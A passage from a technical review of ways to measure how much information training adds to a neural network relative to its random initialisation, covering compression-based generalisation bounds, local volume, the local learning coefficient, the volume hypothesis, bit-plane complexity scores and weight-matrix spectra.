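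*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) got round this by counting each token as an example. It reported meaningful bounds for LLaMA 2 models with up to 70 billion weights, rounded to two bits each. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, then tightened the formula. With L the length of the model's code in bits, D the number of training tokens and V the number of different tokens, the complexity per token is about C = L·ln 2 / D, and

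test loss ≤ training loss + C·ln V + (Σ + √2)·√C,

where Σ reflects how much the loss varies from token to token. The losses are in nats, and a model that guesses uniformly has a loss of ln V, so a bound above that is worthless.

For a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, ln V is about 10.8. A compute-optimal model stored at 4 bits per weight has C = 4 × 0.693 / 20, or about 0.14. If we leave out Σ, the bound allows the test loss to exceed the training loss by about 2.0 nats. At 1 bit per weight, it allows a gap of about 0.64 nats.

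The 2025 paper measured Pythia models at 4 bits per weight by rounding, and also tried the corrected prequential length. The corrected length grew as roughly 600,000·√N bits, where N is the number of weights. This is about 19 bits per weight at a billion weights, far worse than rounding, but the two methods would give equal lengths at around 20 billion weights. The result suggested that larger models store less information per weight, although the correction could not prove it.

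Requential coding gave a valid code and showed the same trend. In Qiu and colleagues' compute-optimal runs, its bound was tighter than one based on lossless 4-bit rounding and improved as the models grew. For a character-level model with 247 million weights, the guaranteed gap was 0.26 nats per character. With the data fixed at 2 billion characters, the bound on test loss fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats as the number of weights rose from 1.7 million to 247 million. The guaranteed gap would shrink to zero if the power law for bits per weight continued indefinitely, but the tests only went up to about a billion weights.

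These guarantees concern next-token prediction in contexts taken from the training text. They apply to a slightly altered model, which mixes a small share of uniform guessing into its predictions. They don't directly limit errors on whole new documents or in text that the model writes.

Training repeatedly on the same data weakens the guarantee. Qiu and colleagues trained a model for several passes over the same 100 million tokens. The training loss kept falling, but the complexity terms rose faster, and the bound was best after about one pass. The widening gap between the training loss and the bound matches the gradual overfitting expected of a model that has begun to memorise. A code that stores every weight at 4 bits has the same length after one pass as after ten, so its length does not reflect this change.

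A similar bound covers models that start from a pretrained network. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) studies language models tuned on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and coding. The pretrained weights replace the random initialisation, so the bound counts only the change made by tuning, provided nobody chose those weights by looking at the tuning examples.

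Zhu and colleagues first tuned a teacher without tightly limiting the size of the change. They then trained a student to imitate it, restricting the student's change to combinations of a few fixed random matrices, and rounded the resulting numbers. The bound depends only on the student, so the teacher's complexity does not increase it. On average, the student's change compressed to about 1/15,000 the size of the teacher's, and the student kept 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy.

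The bound subtracts a penalty from the accuracy on the training tasks. With a 100-bit change, 10,000 tasks and many answers per task, the penalty is about 6 percentage points at 95% confidence. A 16-million-bit change would make the bound useless. Across four kinds of task, the guaranteed accuracy was 9–51% above the untuned model's accuracy and within 6–11% of the tuned model's measured accuracy.

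### What the code requires and what it describes

Requential coding works only for networks that define a probability distribution a program can sample from, and the sender must be able to calculate each sample's probability under both networks. Language models meet these requirements. A network that outputs a single number, such as the estimated value of a chess position, doesn't meet them without some change to the method, so a code for self-play training has to use the network's move probabilities.

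To calculate the code's length, the sender also needs the teacher's checkpoints from throughout training, or enough data and computing power to produce them. If the sender has only the final weights of a network that someone else trained, it can use that network as a fixed teacher, but the code will be longer because a fixed teacher is far from the student at the start.

In either case the code reproduces the student exactly, but the student only approximates the teacher. Qiu and colleagues compare this to rounding or pruning the weights, which also yields a slightly different network. A short code for the student therefore shows that a simple network can perform about as well as the teacher. It doesn't prove that the teacher's exact weights have a short description other than the teacher's own training data and seed.

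The length is also only an upper bound on the student's complexity, because updates only add bits to the code. Suppose a network learns French and then forgets it completely while learning German. The code still contains the choices that taught it French, even if they left almost no trace in the final weights. In the extreme case, a network could learn something and then return exactly to its initial weights. The program and seed would then describe it in full, but its requential code would still contain the bits from every update. Qiu and colleagues leave open how to remove forgotten information from the code.

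## The share of random networks that behave like the trained one

Replaying a training run requires either the training data or a record of the run. Someone who has only the finished network can still compare it with its untrained state by asking how often a network drawn at random from the initialisation distribution would behave the same way. The rarer such networks are, the more information it takes to pick one out from the rest.

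### Local volume

Scherlis and Belrose call this probability the local volume. They take the trained weights as an anchor and measure how far other weights change the network's behaviour, using the average KL divergence between the two sets of outputs on some test inputs. The region A contains all the weights that one can reach from the anchor in a straight line while the divergence stays below a tolerance, usually 0.01 nats. If μ₀ is the initialisation distribution, the local volume is μ₀(A), and the information content is

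I = −log₂ μ₀(A) bits.

The divergence is zero at the anchor however well the network performs, so the definition also works for untrained networks. An untrained language model typically gives similar probabilities to most tokens. Many other random draws do the same, but hardly any write English, so the untrained model's region is likely to be large compared with that of a model trained to write English.

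The volume is "local" because the region leaves out networks that behave the same but lie elsewhere, such as copies with their hidden units in a different order. Counting those copies would change the figures below very little.

### Measuring the region with random directions

Nobody could draw enough random networks to hit the region of a trained one even once. Scherlis and Belrose instead start inside the region and measure how far it extends:

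1. Draw a random direction in the space of weights.
2. Move from the anchor in that direction and search for the distance r at which the divergence reaches 0.01 nats.
3. Repeat this for 100 to 3,000 directions and average rⁿ, where n is the number of weights.

The volume is the average of rⁿ times the volume of a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. With two weights, for example, the region's area is π times the average of r². Some weights have no effect, such as those attached to a pixel that is blank in every image, so the region would be infinitely long in some directions. To avoid an infinite volume, the full method weights each point along the line by its probability density under the initialisation distribution.

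The average is hard to estimate because each direction's contribution is proportional to how far the region extends in that direction, raised to the power of the number of weights. With 31 million weights, a direction in which the region extends 1% further contributes about 10^134,000 times as much. A few extremely rare directions therefore account for almost all of the volume, and a sample of any practical size will miss them.

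Suppose the region is an ellipsoid in ten million dimensions, with a radius of 1 along half of its axes and 100 along the other half. Its volume equals that of a ball whose radius is the geometric mean, 10. But a random direction mixes all the axes, and the short ones limit the distance to the edge, which is about 1.41 from the centre in nearly every direction. An estimate from randomly sampled directions is therefore too small by a factor of (10/1.41)ⁿ, or about 8.5 million orders of magnitude. Taking a thousand times as many samples would make almost no difference.

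Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by preconditioning, which means sampling directions near the long axes more often and then correcting for that choice. In the ellipsoid example, if the random directions were stretched 100-fold along the long axes, one sample would give the exact volume. The axes of a real network are unknown, so Scherlis and Belrose used the running average of each weight's squared gradient that the optimiser Adam keeps. A low average suggests that the weight can vary a lot without much effect. On a digit classifier with 4,810 weights, this worked about as well as estimating the curvature for each weight separately. Using the full matrix of curvatures, which also covers pairs of weights, hardly improved on plain sampling, and Scherlis and Belrose could not say why.

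Any error is almost certainly an underestimate, because the probability of overestimating the volume by m orders of magnitude is at most 10⁻ᵐ. Each estimate is therefore in effect a lower bound, and the preconditioner that gives the largest estimate is the most accurate.

### Volumes of trained networks

Scherlis and Belrose estimate that the local volume for Pythia 31M, an openly released language model with 31 million weights, is about one in 10^(3.6×10⁸). Landing in that volume by chance would be about as likely as correctly guessing a particular atom in the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row.

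This figure cannot be close to the length of the shortest description. It corresponds to 3.6×10⁸ × log₂ 10, or about 1.2 billion bits, which is 39 bits per weight. A plain file with 32 bits per weight, which Scherlis and Belrose do not consider, takes only 992 million bits and reproduces the network exactly instead of within 0.01 nats. Most likely, the volume is still greatly underestimated even after preconditioning, and each halving of the volume adds one bit to the estimated information. The choice of prior may also contribute. Under a normal distribution, a weight that training has moved to ten standard deviations from zero takes 72 more bits than a weight at zero, whereas the file uses 32 bits for either.

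Comparisons between networks are more reliable than the absolute numbers if the error is similar for each. The Pythia model's local volume fell rapidly early in training and then smoothly, so its information content rose throughout. The estimates followed parallel trends with and without preconditioning.

Scherlis and Belrose also compared two image classifiers with 3.4 million weights each, trained on CIFAR-10. They "poisoned" one by adding a loss term that rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of pictures. The poisoned network still fitted its ordinary training data but generalised worse. By the end of training, it had a smaller local volume than the normal network, and hence more information. This held even when they measured the volume on clean training pictures, on which the two networks behaved almost identically.

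For much of the run, until about step 30,000, the poisoned network instead had the larger volume, probably because the conflicting goals slowed its learning. A large volume can therefore mean either that a network has found a simple solution or that it has not yet learned much, and one has to check the training loss to tell which.

### The local learning coefficient

A local volume depends on the tolerance. The local learning coefficient (LLC) describes how quickly the volume shrinks as the tolerance gets tighter. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, defined it for a minimum of the loss, a point where no small change to the weights gives a lower loss. Let V(c) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is at most c above the minimum. For small c,

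V(c) ∝ c^λ,

where λ is the LLC. (In some cases the formula has an extra logarithmic factor.) With a single weight and a loss of w², the allowed weights run from −√c to √c, so the volume is proportional to c^(1/2) and λ is 1/2. A loss of 100w² gives a narrower range but the same exponent, so the LLC does not measure steepness. It depends on how many directions are flat, and how flat they are:

| Loss near the minimum, for two weights | LLC |
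|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 |
| w₁² (the second weight has no effect) | 1/2 |
| w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ | 1/2 |
| w₁²·w₂⁴ | 1/4 |

If the loss curves upwards in all d directions, the LLC (λ) is d/2, half the number of weights. Neural networks have many flat directions, so their LLC is lower.

In terms of description length, the LLC (λ) is the number of extra bits needed to specify the network each time the tolerance is halved. Making the tolerance ten times tighter takes λ × log₂ 10 extra bits, which is about 17 if λ is 5 and 166 if λ is 50. A network with a lower LLC is simpler in the sense that specifying it more precisely takes less additional information. The LLC does not give the total number of bits, and its definition does not involve the initialisation distribution.

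To estimate it, Lau and colleagues start at the trained weights and take many small gradient steps with random noise added, while a restoring force pulls the weights back towards the starting point. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss along the way − loss at the start),

where n is the number of training examples and β sets how strongly the loss, as opposed to the noise, governs the movement. If the surroundings are flat, the noise barely raises the loss and the estimate is low. The method was accurate on networks without activation functions, for which theorists know the true values, at sizes of up to 100 million weights. In an 18-layer image classifier, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all lowered the LLC and raised test accuracy. Learning rate and batch size had the same kind of effect on geometric complexity.

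### Why the LLC is hard to read before training

An untrained network is not at a minimum of the loss. The loss slopes downwards on one side of it, so about half of any small ball around its weights has a lower loss. The volume within the tolerance therefore does not shrink towards zero as the tolerance tightens, and the formula gives an exponent of zero, which does not measure the network's complexity.

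The estimator still returns a number, but the noisy steps may just lead to lower loss. If the average loss falls below the starting loss, the estimate is negative. According to *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026), a negative estimate shows that the starting point was not a true minimum.

Studies of training checkpoints avoid this by using a stronger restoring force. With this method, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, obtained stable estimates throughout the training of a language model with 3 million weights. Plateaus in the LLC curve divided the run into stages, in which the model learned which tokens follow which, then common longer sequences, and then how to continue a pattern that had appeared earlier in the text. In a smaller transformer trained on regression problems,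 the LLC rose at first but later fell for a time, although training continued to change what the network did. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theoretical explanation for why the estimator works away from a minimum.

The strength of the restoring force also affects the estimate. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) reports that if the weights can move only a very short distance, the estimate mostly reflects the force and the local slope, while if they can move too far, they reach regions of lower loss. It recommends stating how far the weights can move and checking that the trend over training holds across a range of distances. An LLC curve that passes this check can show when a network changed during training, but its value at step 0 does not provide a baseline the way zero distance from initialisation does.

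Local volume does not have this problem because it measures divergence from the network's own behaviour. But its estimates give a very different slope. For Pythia 31M, the volume grew with the tolerance at a rate consistent with an exponent of n/2, the value for a network with no flat directions. A tenfold tighter tolerance would then take about 51 million more bits. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the slope differs because they used the divergence instead of the loss, or because the initialisation distribution limits how much the flat directions can count. The sampling method may be another reason. Hoogland and colleagues point out that a random slice through the loss almost always curves upwards, since it includes some steep directions, and this hides the flat ones. A distance measured along a random line would have the same bias.

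### LLC and compressibility in the Pythia models

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, tested whether the LLC predicts how far one can compress a network. They first proved that, under certain conditions, data can be sent by describing a model and then using it to encode the data, with a total length that exceeds the ideal by about λ·log n for n examples. A less formal argument links λ to the number of levels to which the weights can be rounded. The bits needed per weight should be roughly

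(λ/d) · log₂(1/ε),

where d is the number of weights and ε is the permitted rise in loss. A network with a low LLC sits in a roomier region, so coarser rounding leaves it inside.

They applied this to Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, at checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000. For each checkpoint they looked for the smallest number of levels that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. Both this number and the estimated LLC increased during training, so the networks became harder to compress. The relation between the two was nearly linear over a large part of each run, with an R² of at least 0.98.

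This is good evidence that the estimator tracks something real, though the R² makes it look stronger than it is. The fits leave out some checkpoints that did not follow the line. Any two quantities that rise steadily during training will be correlated, and plotting the number of levels against the training step gave similar curves. The formula also predicts a straight line for the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of levels, although over a narrow range it is hard to tell whether bits or levels follow a straight line.

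Other kinds of compression were less closely related to the LLC. Replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones mostly became harder as the LLC rose, but for the largest model the trend levelled off late in training. Adding noise in proportion to each weight gave the expected result, but adding the same amount to every weight did not, perhaps because the weights changed in size. Removing attention heads at random gave results too erratic to compare.

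The LLC estimates were in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of weights, which is too low to be credible as absolute values. With an LLC of 300 and a tolerance of 0.5, the formula implies that a billion-weight model could fit into 300 bits. The formula leaves out constants and holds only for small tolerances, but Urdshals and colleagues themselves call the values unrealistic. They recommend comparing checkpoints of one model under fixed settings, and note that their theory does not yet cover what a model gains from fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

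### Does training choose solutions by volume?

The poisoned classifier fitted its training data but occupied a smaller region of weight space than the normal one. If this is typical, it may explain why ordinary training so rarely produces such networks. In 2022 Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, which holds that among the weights that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up much more space than those that don't. If so, almost any method of fitting the data would probably find weights that generalise well, and little of this generalisation would be due to gradient descent itself.

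Scherlis and Belrose express the question as a formula. Let A and B be two regions with equally low training loss, and P the probability that training ends in each. Then

log [P(A)/P(B)] = log [μ₀(A)/μ₀(B)] + log [D(A)/D(B)],

where D is the average factor by which training makes a point in the region more likely than it was at initialisation. If A is a billion times larger than B and the second term is small, training will end in A about a billion times as often. The hypothesis says that the first term usually dominates.

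In the strongest form of this idea, the second term is zero, and a trained network is a random network that happens to fit the data. The information added by training would then be −log₂ P(S), where P(S) is the share of all random networks that fit the training set S. For 10,000 yes-or-no labels, this is 10,000 bits if random networks do no better than coin tosses, and less if they favour the true pattern. The number of weights would not matter directly. Scherlis and Belrose doubt this form because gradient descent converges much faster along steep directions than along flat ones, so it does not sample a region evenly. They prefer a version that compares only whole regions.

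Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) present the most detailed evidence in favour in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is gradient descent on small random batches of the training data. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell odd digits from even ones, using 10,000 MNIST images, and stopped when it made no training errors. They then recorded its answers on 100 test images and treated each pattern of answers as a function, which gives 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible functions. They repeated the training and testing a million times from different initial weights.

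For comparison, Mingard and colleagues needed random networks that fit the same 10,000 images. Drawing random weights until a network fit them would have taken far too long, so they took a million samples from a mathematical approximation that is exact for infinitely wide networks. SGD and random sampling produced 913 functions in common. These accounted for 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the random samples, and a few tens of functions made up 90% of each. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for random sampling. Results were similar for other optimisers, for pictures of clothing and, with a weaker correlation, for film reviews. They concluded that the bias of random networks towards simple functions is the main reason for good generalisation, and that the optimiser makes a smaller difference.

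Their test sets were small, and the approximation may not describe networks of ordinary width. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, avoided the approximation by drawing random weights until a network fitted the training set. This limited them to very small training sets, since guessing 32 yes-or-no labels correctly by chance takes about four billion attempts. With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, the random networks averaged about 83% test accuracy, while networks trained by SGD from a standard initialisation reached 96.3%.

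Chiang and colleagues had found no such gap. Peleg and Hein traced this to the initial weights Chiang's group used, which were so large that the loss almost vanished as soon as the network classified every training image correctly. Training then stalled, and SGD reached only 83.6%. The scale of the weights does not affect random sampling, because multiplying a layer's weights by a positive constant does not change which class a ReLU network predicts. Peleg and Hein also found that widening networks helped SGD but not random sampling, so the benefit of width must come from the optimiser. Making networks deeper worsened the results of both methods.

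Larger training sets have given more favourable results. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, estimated volumes for a small network that separates points on a spiral, and found that most of the space of good fits had very high test accuracy. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement. They used networks of about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. Their program, which ran for up to 645 hours, repeatedly flipped a few weights and penalised combinations of training and test accuracy that it had already visited often. Once it visited all combinations equally, the penalties showed how many networks had each one.

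The table gives the test accuracy of their basic network after it fitted every training image. "Random" is the most common test accuracy among all networks that fit them.

| Training images | Digits, random | Digits, gradient descent | Clothing, random | Clothing, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

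The advantage of gradient descent fell from 30 to 13.5 percentage points on digits and from 27 to 9 on clothing. In some cases it grew, such as for a deeper network on digits, where it rose from 8.3 to 12.6 points between 300 and 600 images. The optimiser clearly matters when there are few examples, but its contribution tends to shrink as the data rule out more of the bad fits. It is unknown whether that contribution becomes negligible in large networks with ordinary weights, because 600 images is still a tiny training set.

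Theoretical results are also mixed. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studied matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a neural network. It proved that the volume hypothesis holds when the network is deep compared with its width, but fails when the network is wide compared with its depth, in which case good generalisation requires gradient descent.

A large volume does not by itself mean that a network generalises well. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, trained networks on 1%, 10% and 100% of MNIST. All of them fitted the smallest dataset, but training on that dataset alone never produced solutions like those found with more data, which generalised better and occupied much smaller regions of parameter space. Adding data removed the large regions of poor solutions, so the small regions of good solutions became the largest remaining.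 Volume is therefore a guide to generalisation only when comparing networks that fit the same data.

Equal test accuracy also does not show that training has sampled by volume. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compared networks that had learned modular arithmetic, some trained with AdamW and others sampled by volume. When both kinds then had to memorise new, noisy examples, the sampled networks kept about 95% accuracy on the original task, while the trained ones dropped to about 75%.

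## Patterns in the weights, with random weights as the baseline

Estimating a local volume or an LLC requires running the network on data, but other measures need only the weights. They treat the weights as a string of digits or as a matrix, and compare it with a randomly generated one. By these measures, a network usually becomes simpler as it trains, even though its information content relative to the initialisation rises.

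### Looking up small patterns in a table

Bakhtiarifard and colleagues call their estimator the Quantized Block Decomposition method (QuBD). It uses tables that other researchers made by simulating very small Turing machines, which are idealised computers with only a few internal states. They counted how often each small pattern of zeros and ones appeared as output. If many machines print a pattern, it probably has a short program, so the tables give it a complexity of −log₂ of its share of all outputs. A share of one in a thousand corresponds to about 10 bits, and one in a million to about 20. The largest practical enumeration covered more than 26 trillion machines and took 450 days of processor time. Even so, the tables only go up to blocks of 4 × 4 digits, so QuBD has to break a network into pieces:

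1. Round every weight to one of 256 evenly spaced levels, numbered 0 to 255, and write the number with eight binary digits.
2. Put the first digit of every weight into one grid, the second digit into another, and so on. Each of the eight grids is called a bit-plane.
3. Cut each bit-plane into blocks of 4 × 4 digits. For each different block, look up the complexity and add log₂ of the number of times the block occurs.
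4. Add up the eight planes and divide by the total for a random object of the same size.

With four binary digits instead of eight, weights at levels 4 and 13 are written as 0100 and 1101. The top plane then contains their first digits (0 and 1), the next plane their second digits (1 and 1), the third plane their third digits (0 and 0), and the lowest plane their last digits (0 and 1). Repetition lowers the score, because a block that occurs eight times adds only 3 bits more than a block that occurs once. A final score near 100% means the weights look random.

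### How the score changes during training

Bakhtiarifard and colleagues trained four networks, with 0.6 to 13.7 million weights, to classify pictures of clothing. Accuracy rose and the score fell with more training pictures. In a separate run that continued until the network overfitted, the score fell at first and then rose.

They also studied grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but generalises much later. Their network learned addition modulo 97. It made no training errors after the first few passes through the data, but took about 1,000 passes to get the unseen sums right. The score stayed high until then, and kept falling afterwards. In Pythia language models with 70 million to 1 billion weights, the score of the top bit-plane was nearly flat at first and fell only once the loss had levelled off.

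In 100 pretrained image models, the change was concentrated in the top bit-planes, while the lowest planes still looked random. In five of the best-known designs, each with 16 planes, complexity fell clearly only in the top five planes. These models also kept most of their accuracy when their weights were rounded to between four and six bits, so the random-looking bits seem to matter little to what the network does.

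A network's score can fall while it memorises noise, so a falling score does not show that it has learned anything general. Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues (2025), in *Binarized Neural Networks Converge Toward Algorithmic Simplicity*, used a forerunner of QuBD on small networks whose weights are all +1 or −1. For a mid-sized network trained on handwritten digits, the correlation between the score and the training loss was about 0.91. They then gave the same network random inputs with random labels, which it could only memorise. The score still fell with the training loss, with a correlation of 0.72 to 0.77.

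### The 5% and the 95.5%

Two of the QuBD figures seem to contradict each other. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues report that the score of their largest clothing classifier fell to about 5% of its value at initialisation. But a table comparing ordinary training with training that allows for rounding gives 95.5% for an unnamed network.

The table most likely lists the share of the score that was lost, which leaves 4.5%. The column heading is the symbol for the share that remains, but Bakhtiarifard and colleagues call the figures a "complexity reduction" when they discuss the table. An appendix table with the same heading, also captioned as a reduction, gives 89.6%, 94.9%, 97.0% and 96.3% for the four clothing classifiers, from smallest to largest. If these are losses, the larger networks changed more, which roughly matches the main results. Reading them as the shares that remain would reverse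 the order, although the researchers state that the trends were the same.

The figures could also be remainders, with the difference explained by the rounding procedure. The appendix table used clipping, which ignores the most extreme 0.1% of weights when setting the range of levels. In that case, clipping would have removed almost the entire fall in the largest network's score. The paper does not settle the question, but this reading is harder to reconcile with its statement that clipping had a negligible effect on these networks.

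A score of 5% also shows that these classifiers changed differently from the pretrained models. If all eight planes contribute equally to the random baseline, removing the top five would still leave a score of 37.5%. To reach 5%, even the lowest planes must be nearly constant, which means most of the weights were rounded to the same few levels. This would happen if most weights shrank towards zero while a few stayed large. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues trained the classifiers with weight decay, which encourages this pattern.

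### What else can lower the score

The score can fall because the sizes of the weights have changed, even if their arrangement is still random. Suppose the initial weights are spread evenly between −1 and 1 and fill all 256 levels, so every plane looks like a series of coin tosses. Training then shrinks nearly all of them to between −0.1 and 0.1, in no particular order, but a few end up at −1 or 1.5. Rounding now puts almost every weight on levels 92 to 112. In binary, these levels all begin with 01, so the top two planes are nearly constant and the score falls by about a quarter. The file has become more compressible at this level of rounding, but only because the levels are coarse compared with most of the weights.

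If the extremes were −1 and 1 instead, almost every weight would land on levels 115 to 140, which begin with either 0111 or 1000. Each of the top four planes would still look like coin tosses, so the score would hardly fall. But together the four planes would contain only one bit per weight, because the first digit determines the next three. QuBD adds up the planes as if they were independent, so it counts this bit four times. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues acknowledge that shared information makes the score too high. In this example, the overcounting also hides a large change in the weights.

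Most of the apparent simplification depends on how the method treats the most extreme 0.1% of weights. For the 100 pretrained models, the median score of the top plane was 35% without clipping, 78% when the range excluded the most extreme 0.01% of weights, and 89% when it excluded the most extreme 0.1%.

Shuffling the trained weights within each layer, as Teney and colleagues did, would separate the two effects. If the shuffled network scored as low as the original, the arrangement of the weights would have contributed nothing to the low score. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues ran this kind of test on artificial objects with eight symbols. The shuffled copies scored higher on QuBD, which distinguished them from the originals better than the alternatives did. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues did not report the test for trained networks, so it is unclear how much of the fall in score comes from learned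 patterns.

The choice of table may also matter less than splitting the weights into bit-planes. Applying the compression program gzip to the raw weights did not track learning, but applying it to each bit-plane and adding up the results made the trends easier to see.

Large networks cause another problem, called saturation. There are only 2¹⁶, or 65,536, different blocks of 4 × 4 binary digits. If m blocks are drawn at random from H possible ones, the expected share of the possible blocks that appear at least once is

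1 − (1 − 1/H)ᵐ.

A random plane contains 90% of the 65,536 possible blocks once it has about 151,000 blocks, or 2.4 million weights. Beyond that size, a larger network mostly adds copies of the same blocks, and its score grows only with the logarithms of their counts. Doubling a random network from 100 million to 200 million weights adds one bit for each of the 65,536 blocks, or about 65,000 bits per plane. The true description of a random plane would grow by 100 million bits.

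The unnormalised score is therefore a poor estimate of a large network's description length. Dividing it by the score of a random object of the same size helps, because both scores are saturated. Among the 100 pretrained models, the rank correlation between size and score was below 0.2 in every plane, so size does not seem to determine the ranking. But the ratio is not a compression ratio, so halving it does not mean the file could be half as long.

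### The spectrum of a weight matrix

A layer's weights also form a matrix, W, which stretches some inputs more than others. If W has N rows and M columns, the eigenvalues of WᵀW/N measure the squared stretch along M perpendicular directions. A histogram of them is called the spectrum. When the weights are independent draws with mean zero and variance σ², and the matrix is large, the spectrum has a known shape, the Marchenko–Pastur law. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, give its density as

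ρ(λ) = Q/(2πσ²) · √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / λ, with λ± = σ²(1 ± 1/√Q)²,

where Q = N/M is at least 1. No eigenvalues are expected outside the range from λ₋ to λ₊. For a square matrix with σ = 1 the range is 0 to 4, and for one with four times as many rows as columns it is 0.25 to 2.25. *SETOL* (2025) notes that weights drawn from a normal distribution, as is typical at initialisation, follow this law.

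Very small changes to the weights during training can push eigenvalues out of the range if the changes are coordinated. For example, every weight in a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with a standard deviation of 1 could be shifted up or down by 0.063. If the signs of the shifts are random, the top of the range moves only from 4 to about 4.02. If each row and column is instead given a sign, and the sign of each shift is the product of its row and column signs, one eigenvalue jumps to about 6.25. The distance from initialisation is the same in both cases. With shifts below about 0.032, even the coordinated pattern would not produce an outlier. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (2026) describes the same process during training, where there are no outliers at initialisation but several can emerge as updates accumulate.

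Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney studied the spectra of trained networks in a series of papers from 2019 onwards. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) summarises the stages they observed. The spectrum starts out random-like, then a few eigenvalues leave the main range and become clearly separate spikes. In more strongly trained matrices the sharp upper edge disappears, and finally the spectrum has a heavy tail, in which the density falls off roughly as

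ρ(λ) ∝ λ^(−α).

A smaller α means a heavier tail. In the theory of heavy-tailed self-regularisation, values above about 5 or 6 are close to random, values from 2 to 6 are a sign of a well-trained layer, and values below 2 are a sign of overfitting. An open-source program, WeightWatcher, calculates α from the weights alone, which is useful when a company has released a model but not its training data.

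### Do the spectra predict performance?

In *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, Wilson, Hodgkinson, Mahoney and colleagues (2026) looked for a statistical reason why spectra should be informative. They derived a score that uses only the last layer. In its simplest form, the score compares the arithmetic and geometric means of the eigenvalues, and it is lowest when the eigenvalues are all equal. Across many image models, the rank correlation between this score and test accuracy was −0.71, so models with lower scores tended to be more accurate.

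The correlations were −0.66 for Pythia and −0.77 for Qwen3.5, but each comparison covered only six language models. With six points, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 in absolute value to be significant at the usual 5% level. The score did not work for vision transformers, or for models that randomly switch off units before the last layer during training. When Wilson and colleagues tracked single networks over time, the score's correlations with test loss were above 0.9, but they had set one constant using the point of lowest test error, which requires test data.

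The strongest objections come from Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*. They showed that rescaling two neighbouring ReLU layers can set most of the older spectral measures to any value without changing the function the network computes. The rescaling doesn't change the exponent α, which depends on the ratios between eigenvalues. To test α, they trained 100 networks with five hidden layers on handwritten digits. Each layer's average α was between 3.8 and 4.8, inside the recommended range, and the networks reached 96.8% accuracy.

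They then replaced the weights of one layer at a time, either with that layer's initial weights or with a fresh random draw. Many networks still worked well after a middle layer was returned to its initial weights, although that layer's α was now far outside the recommended range of 2 to 6. Other networks failed after a layer was redrawn at random, although the new layer sometimes had an α of around 5. A small share of 10,000 untrained layers also had an α between 2 and 6.

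These results count against α as a measure of how well a network performs. They are less of a problem for α as a test of whether training has changed a layer, since a layer with its initial weights should look untrained. They also show a limit of every measure based on randomness. For some layers, the original random weights work and a fresh draw does not, because the rest of the network has adapted to the original ones. Both sets come from the same distribution, so their spectra cannot be used to tell which set will work.

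Other evidence suggests that a heavier tail is not always better. *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026) compared standard language models with versions that limit the size of internal values instead of normalising them. In one comparison, α was below 6 in 92.2% of the modified model's layers and 63.6% of the standard model's, but the modified model's validation loss was 27.9% higher.

Prakash and Martin trained a small digit classifier for about ten million steps, far past the point where it began to generalise. Its average α fell from 4.0 before generalisation to 2.9 at its best test accuracy, and then to 1.1. By the end, test accuracy had collapsed while training accuracy was still perfect, as the theory predicts when α falls below its lower limit of 2. In a transformer trained on modular addition, however, α rose as test accuracy collapsed.

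They also ran a shuffle test, which QuBD lacks. Shuffling a matrix's entries should restore the Marchenko–Pastur shape if only their arrangement was unusual. Around the time of the collapse, the digit classifier's shuffled matrices still had very large eigenvalues, which must have come from a few unusually large weights. So only some departures from randomness reflect learned patterns rather than just extreme values.

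### Why some measures fall while others rise

QuBD counts the noise in the random initial weights as complexity, while codes that replay a training run leave those weights out of the code length. The same training can therefore lower the QuBD estimate and raise the code length.

Take a network with one million weights, each +1 or −1 at random. Training replaces 200,000 of them, in one continuous stretch, with a learned pattern that takes 30,000 bits to describe. The other 800,000 stay as they were. Further training then overfits the data, and the pattern becomes so irregular that it takes 120,000 bits. Ignoring the few bits needed to locate the stretch, the shortest descriptions are:

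| State of the network | Random start counted as noise | Random start free |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1,000,000 bits | 0 bits |
| Trained | 830,000 bits | 30,000 bits |
| Overfitted | 920,000 bits | 120,000 bits |

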